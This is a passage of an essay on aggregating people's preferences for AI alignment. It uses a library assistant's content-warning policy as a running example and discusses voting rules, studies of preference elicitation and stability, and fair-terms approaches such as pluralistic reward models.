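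A floor at the coin-toss level has one advantage over a total, which is that we can check whether Ada is above her floor without comparing her utilities with anybody else's, because multiplying all of hers by ten can't turn a loss into a gain. But nothing in people's preferences makes a random choice the right baseline. If the library listed a second wording of Open as a separate policy, the 40 people's floor would rise from 4 to 5.5. A preference utilitarian also has no reason to accept a lower total for the sake of a floor, so a floor needs another justification, such as the idea that each person has a claim not to be sacrificed.

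### Disagreement over direction and over strength

In the choices about kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against an option but disagreed about how much it counted. In the choices about trolley problems and language-model responses, many people wanted more of a feature that others wanted less of.

Suppose Ada thinks a year of life gained matters three times as much as a year on the waiting list, and Ben thinks the reverse. They will both still favour a patient who would gain more years and has waited longer. They can disagree only when the two features favour different patients, and averaging their weights gives a compromise that each will often like. But if Ada wants long answers and Ben wants short ones, they will disagree about every extra paragraph. Averaging their weights could produce a model that gives length no weight, which neither of them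 asked for.

One might therefore expect a random dictatorship to do worse when people disagree about direction. The share of the best possible total that it lost follows a slightly different pattern:

| Subject | Main disagreement | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Strength | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | Direction | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | Strength | 0.52 | 31.0% |
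| Trolley problems | Direction | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger, and it was greater for food donation than for language-model responses. Even the trolley problems were far from the worst case for a random dictatorship, because none of the four sets had a few people with very strong preferences opposed by a large majority with weak ones.

### Heart transplants

The kidney respondents said which patient should get an organ. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked people what a transplant system should achieve, and used an algorithm to work out which patients to choose. Each question compared two versions of the American heart transplant system on six outcomes. For example, one version might give recipients an extra 0.7 years of life on average but carry out 95 fewer transplants a year.

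The 26 respondents came from academic communities and answered about 40 questions each. The researchers estimated each person's weights and averaged them:

| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Chance of a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
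| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

They then trained a policy to score well under these weights and simulated it on patient records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the current American policy achieved 66 per cent. However, a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years achieved 92 per cent without using anyone's weights. Most of the improvement over current practice therefore didn't depend on how the researchers combined people's preferences, although the trained policy gave more transplants to disadvantaged patients than the simple one.

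The 95 per cent measures how well the policy carries out the average of 26 people's views, not whether that average is the right target. The researchers chose the six outcomes with clinical experts, so nobody could ask for an unlisted one, such as priority for children. They also dropped people who gave up partway through the questions. Before averaging, they had to put everyone's weights on one scale. Suppose Ada cares only about years of life, while Ben cares equally about years of life and fairness. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average gives years of life three times the weight of fairness. If the *squares* of each person's weights must add up to 1, the ratio falls to about 2.4, because people who care about several things then have more influence. Zilberstein and colleagues note that either scale would do and that other aggregation rules are possible.

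### Two earlier systems

The food donation choices came from a project that tried to run a real service this way. A charity called 412 Food Rescue must decide which organisation should receive each donation of food. Sending it to the nearest one saves volunteers time, but poorer areas may need it more. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each build a computer model of their own views. The models then voted on their behalf by ranking the options for each decision, and the system combined these rankings with the Borda count (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026).

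Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part improved procedural fairness. These findings are good reasons to involve people, but they don't favour the Borda count over another rule. Participants could judge whether a model ranked organisations as they would, but they would have found it much harder to notice if the Borda count picked a different winner than head-to-head majorities would have.

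The other early system was far larger. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used choices from 1.3 million people to learn a model of society's preferences. These people were self-selected visitors to the Moral Machine website, which showed them dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. When a car faced a new dilemma, the system would combine the predicted preferences and pick a winner without holding an actual vote.

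A later paper, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), found that many well-known voting rules would select the same option under certain assumptions about how preferences are distributed across voters. The choice of rule may still matter, because the library's members show that real disagreements need not fit those assumptions. The paper also left open how to stop people from lying about their preferences or voting several times.

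*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raised concerns about fairness when a population contains groups with different moral views. Averaging people's weights, as the heart transplant study did, can create this problem. Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about saving more lives and 30 per cent care only about saving younger people, so the averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If dilemmas involve every mixture of the two considerations equally often, the system chooses the minority's preferred option in only about 26 per cent of the cases where the groups disagree. The share would be 30 per cent if the system followed the preferences of a randomly chosen person in each dilemma.

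A different objection applies to both systems. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Visitors to the Moral Machine could choose whom the car should hit, but they could not say that cities should have fewer cars or lower speed limits.

### Public input into written rules

Developers have also asked the public what rules a language model should follow. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution is a product of aggregation, and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

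In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The project favoured statements with support across groups that tended to vote differently from each other. The usual measure of such support multiplies the rates of agreement in each group. A statement with 70 per cent support in two groups scores 0.49 and beats one with 90 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other, which scores 0.45, although both average 70 per cent. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution and found that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own constitution and was about as capable. The researchers had written the first statements, removed unsuitable proposals, merged similar ones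 and reworded the rest as instructions.

OpenAI's collective alignment project in 2025 gave the public a more limited role, treating participants' preferences as evidence while the company kept the final decision. More than 1,000 people from many countries judged responses to contested questions, and OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes and adopted some of them.

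The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, comes closer to applying an explicit voting rule. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, which follows head-to-head majorities and, when these form a cycle, compares the strength of chains of majorities. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

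This is one of the more attractive uses of aggregation, partly because people can correct the result before it becomes final. It also avoids some of the hardest conflicts. A statement can report that most of the group wants Warn and a minority wants Open, and both sides may think it fair, but a library assistant still has to choose how to respond when a reader asks about a novel.

### Asking the same people again

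All these projects assume that people's answers express preferences they actually have. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeating questions. In two studies, with 30 and 82 people, participants chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people changed their answers about 1 per cent of the time or less. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 per cent of the time. If someone departs from their usual answer 14 per cent of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24).

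A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and found changes of 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. People were less stable when the features favoured different options. Models trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

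Random changes of mind need not alter the result of a vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer Warn to Open, and everyone gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time. The recorded share for Warn is then

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.57

With enough people, Warn still wins. But if the 60 per cent who prefer Warn answer Open 20 per cent of the time, and the 40 per cent who prefer Open always answer Open, Warn gets only 48 per cent of the answers and Open wins.

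People with less stable preferences can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied 100 annotators who rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 will be consistent without much thought, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. Like the filters on hostile preferences, this filter changes the outcome and needs a justification.

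Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined another set of ratings in which one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and sometimes secretly showed them the response they had rejected as though they had picked it. The participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and many explained why the rejected response was better. Few people would care about these unfamiliar texts, so the result is better evidence about routine annotation than about firm moral beliefs.

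Stronger preferences seem to last longer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days. They favoured the same response 74 per cent of the time when they had originally thought it much better, and 59 per cent when they had thought it slightly better. If weak preferences are generally less stable, they will have less influence on the result, which suits a preference utilitarian better than someone who wants everyone to have an equal say.

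When people change their minds permanently, the designer has to decide which answer to follow. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, which would be a reason to give their earlier answers more weight, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later ones. Their choices would look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

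## Fair terms instead of combined preferences

A member's reason for a rating can be more useful to the library than the rating. If she gives Warn a 10 because young teenagers use the website, the library might find another way to protect them, and she might then stop asking for notices. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that designers should stop trying to combine preferences and instead look for terms that the people affected have good reason to accept.

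### Standards that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, defend this conclusion at length. Their argument has five main premises:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons. They judge options by standards such as honesty or beauty, weigh these judgments against each other where they can, and only then prefer one option to another.
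2. A preference ordering leaves those reasons out. It is therefore evidence of what people value, and sometimes poor evidence, for example when people have adapted to oppression.
3. Each AI system has a role, and people who want different things from life can still judge how well it performs that role.
4. People will probably never agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and no AI developer has an incentive to serve everyone impartially.
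5. People can more easily agree on limited standards for each kind of system, because they all gain from having such standards.

They conclude that developers should build many different systems and align each one with standards that its stakeholders have negotiated or would accept.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support the third premise by pointing out that annotators already judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, which is different from reporting what they want for themselves. Designers who confuse the two can make mistakes. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment, but it ignores the writers' claim to their work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

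In the library, the relevant standard is what a good librarian would do. On one common view, a good librarian helps adults find any lawful book, doesn't judge their taste, and doesn't surprise them with passages they would rather avoid. This view rules out Block, at least for adults. To apply the standard, the library needs to know what people expect of a librarian and why. It doesn't need a common scale, because it doesn't have to know whether the 40 feel more strongly than the 35. However, the standard doesn't settle whether Open or Warn is better. Some of the 35 may also think that a good librarian protects public morals, and then the members would disagree about what makes a good librarian instead of about novels.

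A preference utilitarian can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule inside an AI system from the ultimate criterion for judging it. Perhaps people get more of what they want when assistants follow familiar professional standards, just as they do when people keep their promises. The standards would then be a means of satisfying preferences. But the utilitarian would have to abandon them whenever another policy satisfied people more, as Block does on the original ratings.

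### Claims on an AI system

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, reached a similar position earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and not to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In outline, they argue as follows:

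1. AI systems affect many parties in many settings, so they need guidance about conflicts between those parties.
2. Instructions to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, don't give enough guidance.
3. The people an AI system affects are owed a justification for how it operates, and they hold different beliefs about what is valuable.
4. Principles that come out of a fair process can provide such a justification.

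Developers should therefore align AI systems with those principles.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a longer study by Gabriel, Keeling and many colleagues, considers four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense, for example by helping a user to dominate other people or by restricting users too much for a collective goal. The study assumes that the assistant has no moral standing, so only the other three have claims of their own.

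Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as a trustee owes them to a beneficiary, because developers control systems that users rely on but cannot inspect. On this view, developers can breach these duties without harming anyone. For example, a supplier that tuned the library's assistant to keep readers chatting could be disloyal to them even if they enjoyed the conversations. But Lange leaves conflicts between users, which are the library's main problem, for later work.

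Someone can want something strongly without having a strong claim to it. An adult seems to have a strong claim to ask about a lawful novel, and a reader who finds explicit passages upsetting has some claim to a warning. A parent has a claim to guide a young child's reading. A man who merely dislikes his neighbours' taste has little claim to control what they read, however much he wants to. These judgments favour a version of Warn that lets adults switch off the notices. They also give the man's wish little weight while still counting the parent's, which would be hard to do with Dworkin's filter on external preferences.

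Still, the library would have to compare the strength of claims. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. If the library held a lottery in which everyone had an equal claim to their favourite policy, Open would get a 40 per cent chance, Block 35 and Warn 25. If the claims for Block were half as strong because they concern other people's reading, the chances would be about 48, 21 and 30 per cent. The ratings don't provide that half, so someone would have to argue for it.

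Gabriel and Keeling leave such questions to a fair process, but there are several processes to choose from. One is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this prevents people from tailoring the principles to their own advantage, and that the public can examine principles more easily than a large set of separate choices. But the veil doesn't settle the earlier dispute between Harsanyi, whose reasoning favours Block, and Rawls, whose reasoning favours Warn.

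Defenders of preferences can also reply that Gabriel rejected their best candidate too soon. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, defend idealised preferences, outline a theory of ideal observers, and describe an empirical method for estimating what such observers would prefer. If the observers understood everyone's reasons, their preferences would reflect those reasons. This would bring the two sides closer, but the designer would have to say what makes an observer ideal. An observer required to respect adults' freedom to read would reject Block because of that requirement, whatever the members preferred.

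### Finding out what people care about

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think written principles also leave out too much. Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant that has to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The principle's wording doesn't determine which is right.

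One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which describe values and norms in a structured way. These models would restrict what counts as a value, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say. For example, a model might exclude things people want only as a means, such as wealth. It might accept a norm only if a community actually practises it, or accept a new value only if it corrects an omission in an older one.

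In one existing method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to, because of the Bible. After reflection, they described considerations such as whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

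In the library, such interviews might reveal that many of the 40 want curious readers to get a straight answer, and that many of the 35 want nobody to come across explicit passages by accident. An assistant could serve both groups by discussing a novel's plot and themes frankly and quoting explicit passages only on request. None of the three policies allows for this. The method's most attractive feature is that it can find better options, and the library could feasibly interview a hundred people.

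If the members still disagreed about which value was wiser, the algorithm would have to combine their judgments. For example, three equal groups might rank straight answers, no unwelcome surprises, and guidance from parents. If they rank these values as they ranked the policies in the earlier cycle, the majority preferences will form a cycle again, and no value will win a majority against both of the others.

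A preference utilitarian could welcome the interviews as a good way to discover informed preferences, but would find the restrictions on what counts as a value harder to accept. Someone who believes that scripture settles the question of abortion might object that the interview replaced this belief with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

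### Options that are on a par

All these approaches rely on comparing considerations that may be very different in kind. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose neither option seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly larger flat abroad would make emigrating better. It doesn't seem to, so the options are not equally good. Many philosophers conclude that they are incomparable. Chang disagrees, because a squalid enough flat abroad would clearly make emigrating worse, and she doubts that a series of small changes to the flat could turn comparable options into incomparable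 ones.

Assigning one number to each option cannot represent this. If staying and emigrating had the same number, and a larger flat raised the number for emigrating, emigrating with the larger flat would rank above staying. Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. This definition allows a model to have several acceptable sets of weights.

The three librarians in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem each rank a different policy first. If all their weights were acceptable, the three policies would be on a par. Suppose the library improves Open slightly, adding 5 points to each of its totals. All three librarians rate the new version above the old one, but two still prefer Block, because it had led Open by 8 points for one and 10 for the other. As with the flat, the small improvement makes no difference to the choice between Open and Block.

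This shows that adding up preferences may give an imprecise answer, but not that the method is mistaken. A utilitarian can use a range of weights. The librarian did this earlier by allowing a 15 per cent margin of error, and Block still won. Allowing for parity relies less on arbitrary conventions than choosing exact weights does, but it gives fewer definite answers.

Chang thinks that people facing options on a par can commit to one and thereby give themselves a reason to pursue it. Someone can choose a career this way, but a librarian who commits a hundred people to Open needs some authority to do so, and one obvious way to get it is to hold a vote.

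### A setting for each reader

The library could avoid a shared policy by letting each reader choose a setting. If everyone cared only about their own screen, everyone would get a 10, for a total of 1,000, far above Block's 550. Even if all 35 cared only about other people's screens and thought individual settings no better than Open, the total would be 650. But if the 25 also felt that way, the total would fall to 400 and Block would win.

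Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend separate systems where people can't agree and each system has little effect on outsiders. This needs less information than any voting rule, because each reader only has to choose for themselves. But someone must decide which effects on outsiders matter. One of the 35 may say his neighbour's reading harms the town, and the neighbour may say it is none of his business. The library can't settle this by giving each of them their own setting.

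Individual settings also need a default for visitors who haven't chosen, and a rule about who chooses for children. If most visitors never change the default, the members will argue about the default instead. Individual settings therefore work best for matters such as answer length, where hardly anyone minds what other people choose.

### A small set of reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose something between one model for everyone and one for each person. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and require the weighted set to reproduce the annotators' disagreements. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer Warn to Open, reward models with about 60 per cent of the weight should score Warn higher. The average error is

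average over pairs of (weight of the models that prefer y to z − share of annotators who prefer y to z)²

In the library, a single ranking has an error of at least 0.1475. Three reward models, each using one group's ranking and weighted by that group's size, have an error of 0.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows at most in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect set can be computationally hard, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreements that the existing ones fail to reproduce. On four datasets, two to four models matched annotators' disagreements better than any single model that always picks a winner could, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

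Developers can use the resulting models in three ways:

- Show the user several answers, or combine them into one statement.
- Pick the model that best fits the user's stated preference.
- Pick a model at random, with chances that match the weights.

Showing several answers suits a request for advice. It doesn't suit the library's dispute, because an assistant that displays a refusal beside a frank discussion of the novel has in effect adopted Open. Picking the model that fits the user is another form of individual setting, with the same effects on third parties. Random selection resembles the lottery among annotators, but it can give quite different results, because the method doesn't record who made which choice. Both of these sets reproduce every majority in the library exactly:

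| Ranking | Weight in the first set | Weight in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Open, Warn, Block | 40% | 5% |
| Block, Warn, Open | 35% | 0% |
| Warn, Block, Open | 25% | 60% |
| Open, Block, Warn | 0% | 35% |

The first set matches the members' real rankings. The second gives more than a third of its weight to a ranking that nobody holds, and using it would never result in choosing Block, which 35 people like best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't show how many people would put each option first, and that the library would have to ask about more than two options at a time to find out.

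They also show how to remove reward models that disagree with annotators unusually often, though this somewhat reduces accuracy. This might exclude the annotator who wants the assistant to insult foreigners, but only because the view is rare, so it could just as easily exclude a harmless minority. For highly contested questions, they suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than calibration. But a refusal would hardly be neutral in the library case, because it is what the 35 are asking for.

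### What people could accept

Anyone who replaces combined preferences with fair terms must explain what makes terms acceptable. If terms are acceptable because people actually accept them, the account seems to depend on preferences again. Each of the three policies is some group's favourite, so any change will make the group that favours the current policy worse off by its own judgment. If a change required everyone's consent and members consented only to what they preferred, the library would keep whichever policy it started with.

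Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could often rely on what people *would* agree to. Designers could work this out by simulating a negotiation, but they would need to know what people want and what happens if the negotiation fails. The earlier discussion of the Nash product showed how much the choice of this starting point can matter.

Another way is to use Scanlon's idea that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them together. Suppose we measure a member's complaint by how many points a policy costs them compared with their favourite:

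| Group | Open | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| The 35 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The 25 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest complaint | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Warn wins because its largest complaint is smaller than any other option's. But if we multiply the ratings of the 40 by 1.5, the largest complaints become 10 for Open, 12 for Warn and 15 for Block, so Open wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. This version of fair terms depends on interpersonal comparison just as much as adding up ratings does.

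Scanlon would judge complaints by how good people's reasons are rather than by ratings. That avoids the problem of scale, but people also disagree about which reasons are good. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* counts a moral disagreement as reasonable when both outlooks are coherent and compatible with liberal values, such as freedom of thought and tolerance of different ways of life. By that standard, the library might dismiss a demand that no adult discuss explicit novels. But it would be using liberal values to decide whose objections count, and some of the 35 might reject those values.

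Writing the terms down does not help either. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that the principles in an AI system's constitution can come from experts in moral theory or from the people affected, who would again need a way to settle their disagreements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will agree far more easily on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for some norms, such as a rule that assistants must not help users injure others. But people often agree on a norm easily because it is vague. All hundred members might accept that the assistant should respect readers and protect children, but still disagree about all three policies.

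The return objection therefore shows that we can't avoid aggregation altogether, but the two approaches still differ. Under preference utilitarianism, the librarian can tell the 40 only that the others' gains from Block outweighed their loss. A librarian who seeks fair terms would owe the 35 a reason for refusing the block. She might say that the same freedom protects their own favourite books from neighbours who want those books blocked. Some of the 35 might accept this reason and still wish that nobody read the novels, so their ratings would not change.
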